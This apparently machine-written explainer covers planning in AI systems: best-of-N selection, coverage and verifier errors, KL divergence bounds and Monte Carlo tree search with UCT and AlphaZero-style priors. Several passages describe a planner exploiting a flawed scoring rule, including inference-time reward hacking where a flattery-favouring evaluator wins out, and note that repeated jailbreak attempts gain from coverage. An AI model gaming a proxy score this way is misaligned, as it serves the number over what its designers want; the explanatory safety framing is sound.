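# Monte Carlo tree search and generate-and-select planning in powerful AI systems

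## What a planning procedure is and where it sits in an AI system

A planning procedure chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. Computer scientists have built such procedures since the 1950s to prove theorems, play board games and find routes, and developers now also build them around language models. These procedures commonly generate candidate plans, score them and act on the best. The simplest form, best-of-N, samples N complete plans and keeps the one with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) instead builds plans step by step in a tree of possible futures, and spends more effort on branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.

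These procedures matter to AI safety because they can produce plans that their designers never thought of. The designers write or train a way of scoring plans, and the search returns whichever plan scores highest. Engineers want this because it lets a program find moves that they could not, but it also means that a mistake in the scoring can lead the system to take the wrong action.

### A robot with five routes

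A *plan* is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, by which a system tries to bring about a result. For a robot delivering a parcel from a depot to a flat across town, the plan is a list of turns that ends at the right door. One part of the robot's software, the *generator*, proposes five routes. The *environment model* then predicts how long each trip would take and how much charge the battery would have left. Anything that can be used to predict the results of an action counts as an environment model, from the exact rules of chess to a neural network trained on past trips. Finally, the *evaluator* turns each prediction into a number. It might start from 100 points, subtract one for every minute, and subtract another 20 if the battery would finish below 10%.

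| Route | Predicted minutes | Predicted battery left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 24 | 40% | 76 |
| Canal towpath | 19 | 35% | 81 |
| Park path | 17 | 30% | 83 |
| Ring road | 31 | 15% | 69 |
| Hill shortcut | 14 | 6% | 66 |

The robot takes the park path. Its *search budget*, the number of candidates, simulations or tokens that a system uses for one decision, is five. With a budget of two, it would take the towpath if it considered the routes in the order of the table.

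The scoring rule doesn't account for people. If the park path runs through a playground, it may get the highest score of the five even though it is the worst by the designers' standard. The *proxy score* is the evaluator's output, and the *true value* is how good the plan is by the designers' standard. An error in the environment model is a separate problem that a better scoring rule can't fix. If a storm closed the park overnight and the model still shows it as open, the evaluator will correctly score a trip that cannot happen.

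### Habit, planning and replanning

The robot could also act without planning, by using a *policy* that maps each situation directly to an action, such as turning left at a given junction when carrying a given parcel. A policy may be a lookup table or a trained network. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the contrast between planning and acting directly to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who proposed in 1948 that goal-directed behaviour relies on an internal model of the environment, and not solely on the history of past actions and their feedback. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, has a parallel distinction between model-based and model-free methods.

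Planning helps a robot adapt when the world changes. Once somebody marks a bridge as closed on the map, the planning robot takes another route on its next trip, while the robot that runs on habit keeps driving to the bridge until enough failures have changed its policy. Planning also lets an agent learn from less experience. In a textbook demonstration of Dyna, an architecture that learns from both real moves and moves simulated in a model, agents learned to navigate a maze with 47 positions. An agent without planning needed about 25 attempts to come close to the best route. An agent that made five simulated moves for every real one needed about five attempts, and one that made fifty needed three.

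A companion experiment showed a weakness of planning. A shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, but the ordinary Dyna agent never used it. The agent's model contained no shortcut, so the more it planned, the less likely it was to find the new route by exploring.

Behaviour alone does not always show whether a system is planning. A tic-tac-toe program that calculates each move from the rules can play exactly the same games as one that looks up each move in a table.

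A planner also needs a rule for how long to stick with a plan. The robot can commit to the park path at the depot and carry out every turn, or it can make the first turn, check where it is and search again. Committing takes one search, and a person can read the complete plan before the robot moves. Replanning takes a search at every step, but the robot can then account for a locked gate in its next search rather than keep pushing against it. MCTS programs for board games replan by searching from the current position, playing one move, and searching again from the position that follows. A supervisor who approves a replanning robot's route at the depot has approved only its first turn, because later searches can change the rest.

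### Three places where search can sit

A planning procedure is most visible when it is ordinary code that runs around a neural network at decision time. The network generates or scores candidates, and the surrounding program stores them and selects the best one. Here the search budget is a setting that an engineer can change. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tree search in large language models, describes the reward in such a search as a transient signal that guides work on a single problem without changing the network's parameters.

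Search can also be used in training. Developers run it while building the system, collect the best results and train the network to produce such results directly, a step known as *distillation*. Wei and colleagues therefore give tree search two roles, as a temporary optimizer for the problem at hand and as a source of lasting knowledge in the parameters. A robot whose network learned from a million searched routes might run no search code at all, but it would still have learned from an evaluator that didn't take playgrounds into account.

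The last place a planning procedure could sit is in the network's own weights, where training might produce a computation that generates and compares options although nobody wrote it. *Searching for Search*, an essay on this possibility, says that researchers have very little idea which algorithms neural networks learn, and that "search" has no clear definition. A claim that an AI system "uses search" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies where the search happens. One can document search code, but search in the weights is a hypothesis that needs evidence from the particular network.

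### From generate-and-test to AlphaGo

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, in the mid-1950s. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958), they describe giving it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, and 52 theorems to prove in order. It proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each. They estimated that an exhaustive search of all possibilities, the main alternative they had devised, would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in a few minutes.

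A further experiment showed how much the program's success depended on the axioms and theorems it was given. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had the earlier theorems in memory, but failed when it had only the axioms. Newell and colleagues then gave it a single earlier theorem as a hint, and it found a proof in fifteen minutes. The standard for a valid proof was the same in all three runs.

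Two decades later, Newell and Simon stated the idea in general form in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. Stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. But knowing how to recognize a solution is not enough to construct one. Chess has a perfect test, checkmate, but no known generator produces only winning moves. Programs therefore generate many moves and rate them by measures that Newell and Simon called approximate and "often erroneous".

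The lecture also described how quickly search trees grow. If every position offers B moves and a program looks D moves ahead, the tree has B<sup>D</sup> branches at its deepest level. Thirty moves per position and a depth of four give 810,000 branches. Chess programs of the time grew trees of a million branches or more, whereas grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The lecture attributed the difference to selectivity in the generator, since most of the bad moves never occur to a grandmaster. The amount of search is therefore not a measure of intelligence. No search can do better than chance if the solutions are scattered at random, because a generator needs some pattern to exploit.

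Newell and Simon were wrong to think brute-force chess unpromising. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with an enormous search on special hardware. Their point about generators and evaluators lasted better. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned its evaluator by playing against itself and searched only a few steps ahead. Tesauro found that deeper search gave better moves but took longer. Backgammon programs also used *rollouts*, in which the computer plays a position to the end many times with random dice and averages the results. In 2006 Rémi Coulom and, separately, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced the central ideas of MCTS, which uses sampled games to decide where to grow a search tree. Largely because of MCTS, Go programs rose from weak amateur level in 2005 to about 6 dan, a master's rank, by 2015.

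In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles in Go. It combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who would win. Training had produced much of what older work called the generator and the evaluator, so nobody could find their errors by reading the program.

### Search that begins with an easier problem

Proposing candidates and pruning the bad ones is one family of search among several. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) distinguishes this family, which he calls "babble and prune", from other kinds of search. He had found that people meant very different things by "search", and that many pictured only babble and prune.

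His counterexample is a trip to the grocery store. People don't plan one by listing complete trips and scoring them. A shopper with a tight calendar and a dozen shops nearby picks a time first and leaves the choice of shop for later. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours the end of the day. Each of these considerations rules out many plans that the shopper never formulates.

The best-understood method of this kind is *problem relaxation*. A planner ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, it can ignore the walls. The shortest path is then a straight line to the exit, so in the real maze the planner first tries the corridors that shorten the straight-line distance. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, relies on such estimates. To find a road route from Los Angeles to Seattle,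 it extends partial routes, through Sacramento or San Francisco, and always continues from the place where the distance covered plus the estimated distance remaining is smallest.

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a procedure that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It can accept a new goal without being rebuilt and call itself on subproblems, such as planning the Los Angeles to Sacramento stretch of a longer trip. Its shortcuts also carry over between goals. For example, a person short of time does well to choose a time slot first, whether the errand is buying groceries or seeing a film, because the time constraint comes from the person's circumstances rather than the goal.

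He argues from this that training may well produce general-purpose search inside networks, since one compact procedure can do the work of many special ones and training favours compact solutions. Ivan Vendrov, replying under the post, found the point about general methods for making shortcuts persuasive but rejected the one about compactness. If training favoured compact solutions so strongly, he would expect developers to be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in 2022 he put the practical limit at about a factor of two. Neither reported that anyone had found such a search in a network.

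Leon Lang objected that proposing does not really go away, because a computer that looks up open shops still runs through a database of candidates. Wentworth answered that proposing scales very badly with the number of dimensions in a problem but works well on small pieces, and that most of the work is cutting the problem into those pieces. That seems right, and it means one planner can use both methods at different levels. Oliver Sourbut thought the definition too broad because it seems to include inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, which doesn't compare options. He would limit it to algorithms that weigh proposals. His narrower definition is more useful for safety work, since a procedure that weighs proposals has proposals to inspect and a scoring rule to check. Best-of-N and MCTS both fit his definition. If a planner uses relaxation, an inspector would also want to know which constraints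 it drops at the start and whether it restores all of them.

### Questions that decide whether a planner is safe

A planner can choose only from the candidates its generator produces. If a robot's generator proposes only routes along public paths, the robot will never cut through a private garden, however highly its evaluator would score that route. This limit holds even if the evaluator is poor, but it also excludes good routes that the generator doesn't propose.

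*What scores them?* The rule in the example counts minutes and battery charge, so the robot will trade away anything else for a minute.

The number of candidates the system tries can change which one it selects. With two candidates it chose the towpath, and with five it chose the park. Five thousand candidates might include a route along a motorway, which is quick and uses little battery but is unacceptable for reasons that the rule omits.

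The predictions in the table extend only to the first delivery. Suppose a second parcel in the afternoon needs a third of the battery. The park path leaves 30%, which is too little, and the towpath leaves 35%, so a planner that predicted as far as the evening would make the better choice, the towpath. Predicting further ahead also introduces plans with intermediate steps that nobody asked for, such as occupying a public charging point all morning.

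Operators can inspect the options a planner considered if it records them. Newell and colleagues could instruct the Logic Theorist to print the subproblems it worked on and the methods it tried, including those that failed. A robot that logs its five routes and their scores gives its operators a similar record, so they can notice a playground on a route before the robot sets off. If a network has been trained on the results of earlier searches and now picks a route without searching, there is no list of rejected routes, and the operators see only the turn it makes.

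## Generating several plans and picking the best

Best-of-N works in three steps: sample, score and select. No candidate depends on another, so a program can draw all N at once.

Suppose a developer uses best-of-N to fix a bug. The program asks a language model for 50 patches, runs the project's tests on each one and keeps the patch that passes the most tests. The patches can differ because the model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. Even if the tests run perfectly, this method fails if none of the 50 patches fixes the bug. It can also fail when one of them does, if a broken patch gets an equal or higher score.

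Researchers therefore measure two quantities. *Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the N candidates is good, and benchmark tables often list it as "pass@N", with pass@1 for a single attempt. *Selection* is the probability that the evaluator picks a good candidate when there is one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) multiplies the two to get the probability of success. With coverage of 90% and selection of 50%, the system succeeds 45% of the time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *generation-verification gap* for the difference between coverage and the success rate, which is 45 percentage points in this example.

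### How coverage grows

If each candidate is good with probability p, then N independent candidates are all bad with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, and coverage is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. For p = 0.05 and N = 50, the chance that every candidate is bad is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.08, so coverage is about 92%. A generator that fails 19 times out of 20 will therefore usually produce something good within 50 tries. For this generator, every 14 or so additional candidates halve the chance that all of them are bad.

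The formula describes a single problem, and it overestimates coverage when people apply it to the average p over a whole benchmark. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 10% of the time and the other half never. The average p is still 0.05, but 50 candidates now give coverage of only about 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the problems the model never solves. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula with an average p is only an upper bound whenever problems differ in difficulty.

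In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked the formula on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all the problems improved much more slowly, following a power law, because the problems still unsolved after many attempts were the ones with a tiny p. They found the same pattern in data on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request, so an attacker who can keep trying also benefits from coverage.

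Candidates can also resemble each other. If a program is limited to one approach to the bug and generates 50 patches that use it, the patches share the approach's mistakes. If the approach has a 5% chance of being right, coverage stays near 5% however many patches the model writes. Fresh draws from the same prompt aren't all tied to one approach in this way. Bay and Yearick compared five runs in which a small model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems, and the success rate on a given problem barely changed from run to run. They conclude that repeated draws are close to independent once the difficulty of the problem is fixed. Independent draws can still look alike, because a model that strongly favours a wrong approach will keep drawing it. In the formula, this appears as a small p for that problem.

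In *Large Language Monkeys*, a large early experiment on repeated sampling, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 candidate solutions per problem in mathematics and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs from GitHub, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one attempt succeeded for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. However, repeated sampling did not help models that lacked the needed ability. Models in the Pythia family solved none of the competition programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

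Those models are now old, but newer small models also gain from repetition. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested models on command-line tasks, such as repairing code or configuring a server. Tmax-9B, a model small enough to run on a consumer device, completed 55.1% of the tasks in one benchmark on a single attempt and 84.0% at least once in 32 attempts. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, completed 72.8% on a single attempt. On a harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B needed all 32 attempts to match GLM-5.2's single-attempt result.

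### Searching over plans in words

One way to raise coverage is to generate candidates that differ in their ideas instead of their details. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) noticed that repeated sampling often produced programs that made the same mistake with small variations. They had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 programming problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Usually, nearly all the programs from a given sketch worked or nearly all of them failed, so success depended far more on the idea than on how the model turned it into code.

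Their method, PlanSearch, searches over plans in ordinary language and leaves the code for last:

1. The model lists observations about the problem, typically three to six.
2. The program forms every combination of up to two observations, including the empty one. Four observations give 11 combinations.
3. For each combination, the model derives further observations, and the program combines those in the same way.
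4. The model turns each resulting set of observations into a solution in words. The program then tells it to assume that this solution is wrong, and the model criticises it and proposes another.
5. The model translates every solution into pseudocode and then into Python.

This usually produces 300 to 400 programs for one problem. Many of the observations may be false, but they lead the model to ideas it would rarely generate without them.

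With PlanSearch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a pass@200 of 77.0% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition programming problems. Wang and colleagues compared this with the best pass@1 of any model without search, which was DeepSeek-Coder-V2's 41.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass@1 was 40.3%. Its pass@200 with plain repeated sampling, 55.6%, is a fairer comparison because it also allows 200 attempts. PlanSearch uses more computation per program, but Wang and colleagues found that it still performed better on an equal compute budget once the budget was large enough.

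Pass@200 measures coverage: it counts a problem as solved if any of 200 programs passes all the tests. A user who needs one program would still have to find one that works. LiveCodeBench problems come with a few public tests, and when Wang and colleagues discarded every program that failed those, PlanSearch reached 77.1% within 20 submissions, a tenth of the number pass@200 allows. On a single try, PlanSearch often did worse than ordinary sampling, including with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because spreading attempts over more ideas makes each idea, including the right one, less likely to be tried.

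The result is dated. Even in 2024, o1-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, had a pass@200 of 90.8% with plain sampling, and PlanSearch raised this only to 91.3%.

### Finding the good candidate

A proof checker is close to a perfect selector. Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a program can return any proof that Lean accepts. The success rate then equals coverage, the share of problems for which at least one generated proof is correct. Most tasks have no such checker, and even in mathematics Lean cannot process every proof.

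Small errors in a checker greatly lower the success rate, because bad candidates usually outnumber good ones. If p is again 0.05 and the checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, then among 1,000 candidates, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The checker accepts 45 of the good ones and 95 of the bad ones, so a random pick from the accepted candidates is good only 32% of the time. With 50 candidates, coverage is 92% but the success rate is about 32%, and drawing 5,000 candidates would not raise it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* states more generally that success levels off at the checker's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are good.

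*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how much accuracy can fall when the checker makes mistakes. A model with about a billion parameters answered grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set. A single answer was right 20.9% of the time, and using a perfect checker to pick from 32 answers raised this to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts cut accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% cut it to 28.7%. A checker that looked only at the format of an answer reached 21.3%, hardly better than no selection.

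*Unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones, can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. A wrong program can pass because no test covers its mistake. Brown and colleagues found that on 35 of 122 competition problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct, sometimes because a problem allowed several outputs and the test accepted only one. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results on the same patch.

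When nobody has written tests, a model can write them, but its tests may not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates the causes of failure when a model makes 500 attempts per problem. On LiveCodeBench, the existing selection rule CodeT chose a correct program for 26.3% of the problems. The best possible use of the same test results would have reached 34.0%, and a perfect selector about 43%. For the other 57%, none of the 500 programs was correct, so a developer would work on the generator. On BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, the weak point was the tests, so a developer would work on those instead. Even the best use of the test results would have solved 18.6 percentage points fewer problems than a perfect selector, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on every test.

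*Majority vote* needs no checker. The program collects the final answers and returns the most common one. This suits problems with short answers, but long programs or plans rarely match each other exactly. Extra samples also can't fix the vote when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. As the number of samples grows, the 40% answer wins more and more reliably, so the success rate falls from 30% towards zero while coverage rises towards 100%. If the 40% were split among many different wrong answers, the right answer would win with the same 30%.

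Bay and Yearick measured this limit on the 500 mathematics problems. Coverage climbed to 88% over 256 samples, while the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64. With a stronger model on the easier GSM8K problems, coverage reached 100% and the vote's accuracy reached 87%. A trained evaluator helps most when the vote fails. In *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026), voting was almost perfect when most samples were right, and the evaluator added nothing. When correct answers were in the minority, the evaluator chose a correct one 92.9% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle, but only 38.3% of the time on GSM8K.

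A *reward model* is a network trained to score outputs, often on people's choices between pairs of answers. It can score essays or plans that have no single right answer, but it also learns the biases in its training data, such as a preference for longer responses. Brown and colleagues tried majority vote, a reward model and a combination of the two on a harder set of mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the selector that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%.

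The selectors may have failed because the model reached the right answers by luck, leaving no sound reasoning for them to detect. Brown and colleagues checked this by reading 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems, and over 90% used sound reasoning, which a better evaluator could have detected. But *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports evidence of lucky answers on harder problems. Coverage over 16 samples was 68.9%, against 38.0% after selection, and the gap was 8.5 points wider than at eight samples. A critic model then examined solutions that ended in the correct answer and rejected the reasoning in most of them. People who audited 20 of the critic's verdicts agreed with all 20. Part of the coverage in that experiment was therefore luck and should not be counted when a valid argument is required.

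Developers can also ask a language model to judge the candidates, including ones it generated itself. Suvarna and colleagues gave several judges the same pool of 32 attempts per task, all generated by the small model Qwen3.5-9B. They recorded how often each judge's choice worked.

| Selector | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts | 54.2% | 35.8% |
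| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect selector | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Repetition currently helps a small model produce good work much more than it helps the model recognise that work. Self-judgment is better than chance, but on the easier benchmark, TBLite, it recovers only 28% of what a perfect selector would gain. In one task, only one of 32 attempts worked, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of the 32 as successes. GLM-5.2 picked the working attempt every time. These judges only read a record of each attempt, and a judge that ran its own tests might do better.

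Several weak evaluators together can do better than one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared 33 reward models and model judges, whose success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points. Weighting them by reliability beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. Their system, Weaver, estimates the weights mostly from how often the evaluators agree, so it needs few labelled examples. It chose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. The estimate relies on the evaluators making mistakes independently. If most of them favour long answers, their agreement makes a long wrong answer look trustworthy.

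### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N changes what a system tends to produce without changing the generator. The standard measure of this change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the generator's distribution. For each output, we divide its probability under best-of-N by its probability under the generator alone, then take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over the outputs that best-of-N returns, measured in *nats*. It is zero if selection leaves the distribution unchanged.

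The calculation is short if no two outputs have the same score and each output is rare. Let an output's position u be the fraction of single draws that score below it, so that a single draw's position is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u<sup>N</sup>, so its density at u is Nu<sup>N−1</sup>. A single draw has density 1, so the divergence is the average of ln(Nu<sup>N−1</sup>) over best-of-N draws, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

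Many papers gave this as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close to exact when the N draws are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long texts, but it can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. If a generator outputs "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the evaluator scores "yes" higher, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by a more general method.

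| N | Coverage if p = 0.05 | Highest chance of outscoring a fresh draw | Largest divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 56% | 94% | 1.84 |
| 50 | 92% | 98% | 2.93 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 5.91 |

The third column gives another result from Beirami and colleagues, who show that the best of N draws outscores a fresh draw with probability at most N/(N + 1).

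At N = 16, the bound is about 1.8 nats, so a typical output of best-of-16 is at most about six times as probable as it was under the generator alone. The bound grows slowly with N because selection can only choose among outputs that the generator draws. An output that appears once in a million draws will almost never be among 16, whatever score it would get. Doubling N doubles the chance of drawing it and adds less than 0.7 nats to the bound. No single output can become more than N times as probable as before, which limits how far selection can favour a rare bad plan.

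The divergence measures how much the output has changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. Suppose one developer selects among 16 proofs with an exact checker that also ranks the valid ones by length, and another selects among 16 essays with a reward model that favours flattery. Both divergences can be close to 1.8 nats. The first developer gets a valid proof whenever the sample contains one, while the second gets the most flattering essay. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, with an imperfect evaluator, true value can rise at first and then fall as N grows, even while the proxy score keeps improving.

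## Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Best-of-N scores plans only once they are complete, so it does as much work on a plan with a hopeless first step as on one with a good start. Monte Carlo tree search scores plans while they are still partial and uses each score to decide where to search next.

Two papers from 2006 set out the method. In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom grew a tree one simulated game at a time and used this approach in Crazy Stone, a program that played Go on a small 9×9 board. In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced the selection rule UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). Both papers cite a similar earlier algorithm by Chang, Fu and Marcus.

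### One simulation

The search tree has a node for each state the program has stored and a branch for each action it could take there. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the program keeps two numbers. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have taken the action, and Q(s,a) is the average result of those simulations. Every simulation goes through four phases:

1. *Selection.* The program starts at the root, which is the current state, and follows the branch with the highest selection score. It does the same at the next node, and continues until it reaches a state that isn't in the tree or the end of the game.
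2. *Expansion.* It adds the new state to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* It estimates how good the new state is. Early programs played random moves to the end of the game and used the result, which is called a *playout*. Later ones ask a value network. If the game has already ended, the program uses the real result.
4. *Backup.* It carries the estimate back to the root. Each branch on the path gains one visit, and its average moves towards the new estimate.

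If a branch has four visits and an average of 0.5, and the fifth simulation returns 1, the new average is (4 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.6. In a two-player game, the program flips the sign of the values at alternate levels, because a good result for one player is bad for the other.

When the search budget runs out, the program usually plays the root action with the most visits. Kocsis and Szepesvári's algorithm instead returns the action with the highest average, which is riskier when visits are few, since an action tried twice can have a high average by luck. An action collects many visits only if its average stays high as the program keeps testing it.

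### Two rules for selection

The selection phase has to balance two aims. The program should return to actions that have scored well, to measure them precisely, but it should also try neglected actions in case their early results were misleading. Statisticians study this balance in the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide which to play next. Kocsis and Szepesvári treated each node of the tree as a separate bandit problem and each action as a machine. The UCT rule selects the action with the highest value of

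Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)).

The first term is the action's average so far, and the second is an exploration bonus. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, so an action's bonus rises slowly while the program tries other actions and falls when the program tries that action. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus relative to the average. Suppose a state has 100 visits and *c* is 1. An action with 50 of those visits has a bonus of 0.30, and an action with five has a bonus of 0.96. The program will therefore pick the rarely tried action even if its average is 0.6 lower.

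The logarithm comes from a confidence interval. If c is √2 and an action's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution between 0 and 1, the probability that the action's true mean exceeds its selection score after *t* plays is at most 1/t<sup>4</sup>, or one in 10,000 after ten plays.

UCT tries every action at a node once before it tries any action twice, since an untried action has an infinite bonus. That is wasteful in Go, where an empty full-sized board offers 361 moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, uses a policy network to suggest where to look first. Its rule selects the action with the highest value of

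Q(s,a) + c·P(s,a)·√N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

P(s,a) is the *prior*, the probability that the policy network gives the action before any search. The bonus is proportional to the prior, so an action with a prior of 40% starts with 40 times the bonus of an action with a prior of 1%. The 1 in the denominator keeps the bonus of an untried action finite, so the program can search a position for a long time without ever trying a move that the network considers unlikely.

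### A worked example

In this example, a position has three legal moves, and values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The policy network gives move A a prior of 60%, B 25% and C 15%. To keep the arithmetic short, every simulation through A returns 0.1, every one through B returns −0.1 and every one through C returns 0.8. C is by far the best move, but the program has no evidence of this until it tries C. Here c is 2, N(s) is the number of simulations so far, and untried moves have an average of 0.

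| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Visits to A, B, C | Average of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.1, –, – |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | A | 2, 0, 0 | 0.1, –, – |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.42 | B | 2, 1, 0 | 0.1, −0.1, – |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.52 | A | 3, 1, 0 | 0.1, −0.1, – |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | A | 4, 1, 0 | 0.1, −0.1, – |
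| 6 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.67 | C | 4, 1, 1 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.17 | C | 4, 1, 2 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.8 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1.06 | C | 4, 1, 3 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.8 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.01 | C | 4, 1, 4 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 | C | 4, 1, 5 | 0.1, −0.1, 0.8 |

All three scores are zero at the start, and the program breaks the tie in favour of the highest prior. By the sixth simulation, C's bonus has grown enough for C to overtake A. The program then stays with C, and after ten simulations it plays C, the most visited move.

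With a budget of five, the search would have played A without visiting C. With a budget of eight, it would still have played A, by four visits to three, although C already had a far higher average. So the prior delays the discovery of a good move, and choosing by visit count delays the switch to it a little further.

The delay grows quickly as the prior shrinks. If the network gives C a prior of 1% and moves the other 14 percentage points to A, the program first tries C on the 145th simulation. UCT, which ignores priors, would try C by the third simulation in either case. But in a position with 200 legal moves, UCT would need 200 simulations to try each move once before it tried any of them again. A good prior lets the program skip most of those simulations, but if the prior for the best move is too low, the search can end before the program finds that move.

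### What convergence guarantees

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem is that, in problems with a fixed number of steps and a fixed number of actions at each step, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root goes to zero as the number of simulations grows without limit. The idea is that ln N(s) never stops growing, so every neglected action eventually gets another visit. Meanwhile, the better actions take a growing share of the visits, so the average at each node approaches the value of its best action.

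The proof has a disputed step. Ordinary bandit theory assumes that a machine's payouts don't change over time, but in a tree the results that reach a higher node drift as the program learns to choose better moves lower down. Kocsis and Szepesvári handled this drift with an argument that works upwards from the leaves, but left out most of the proofs for lack of space. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call the proof incomplete and establish convergence for a rule whose bonus grows as a power of the number of visits instead of its logarithm. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) traces the objection to an assumption of independence that doesn't hold in practice. The AlphaZero-style bonus also grows with a power of N(s), but it includes a prior, so the theorem for the repaired rule doesn't automatically apply to it.

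An engineer also can't infer from a guarantee about the limit how good the choice is after 800 simulations. In some problems, UCT chooses well after relatively few. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random game trees in which the sum of the values of all the moves decides the winner. For a tree with B moves per turn and D turns, the number of simulations UCT needed grew roughly as B<sup>D/2</sup>. With two moves and twenty turns, B<sup>D/2</sup> is about a thousand, while the tree has about a million possible endings. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs at the time, scaled the same way.

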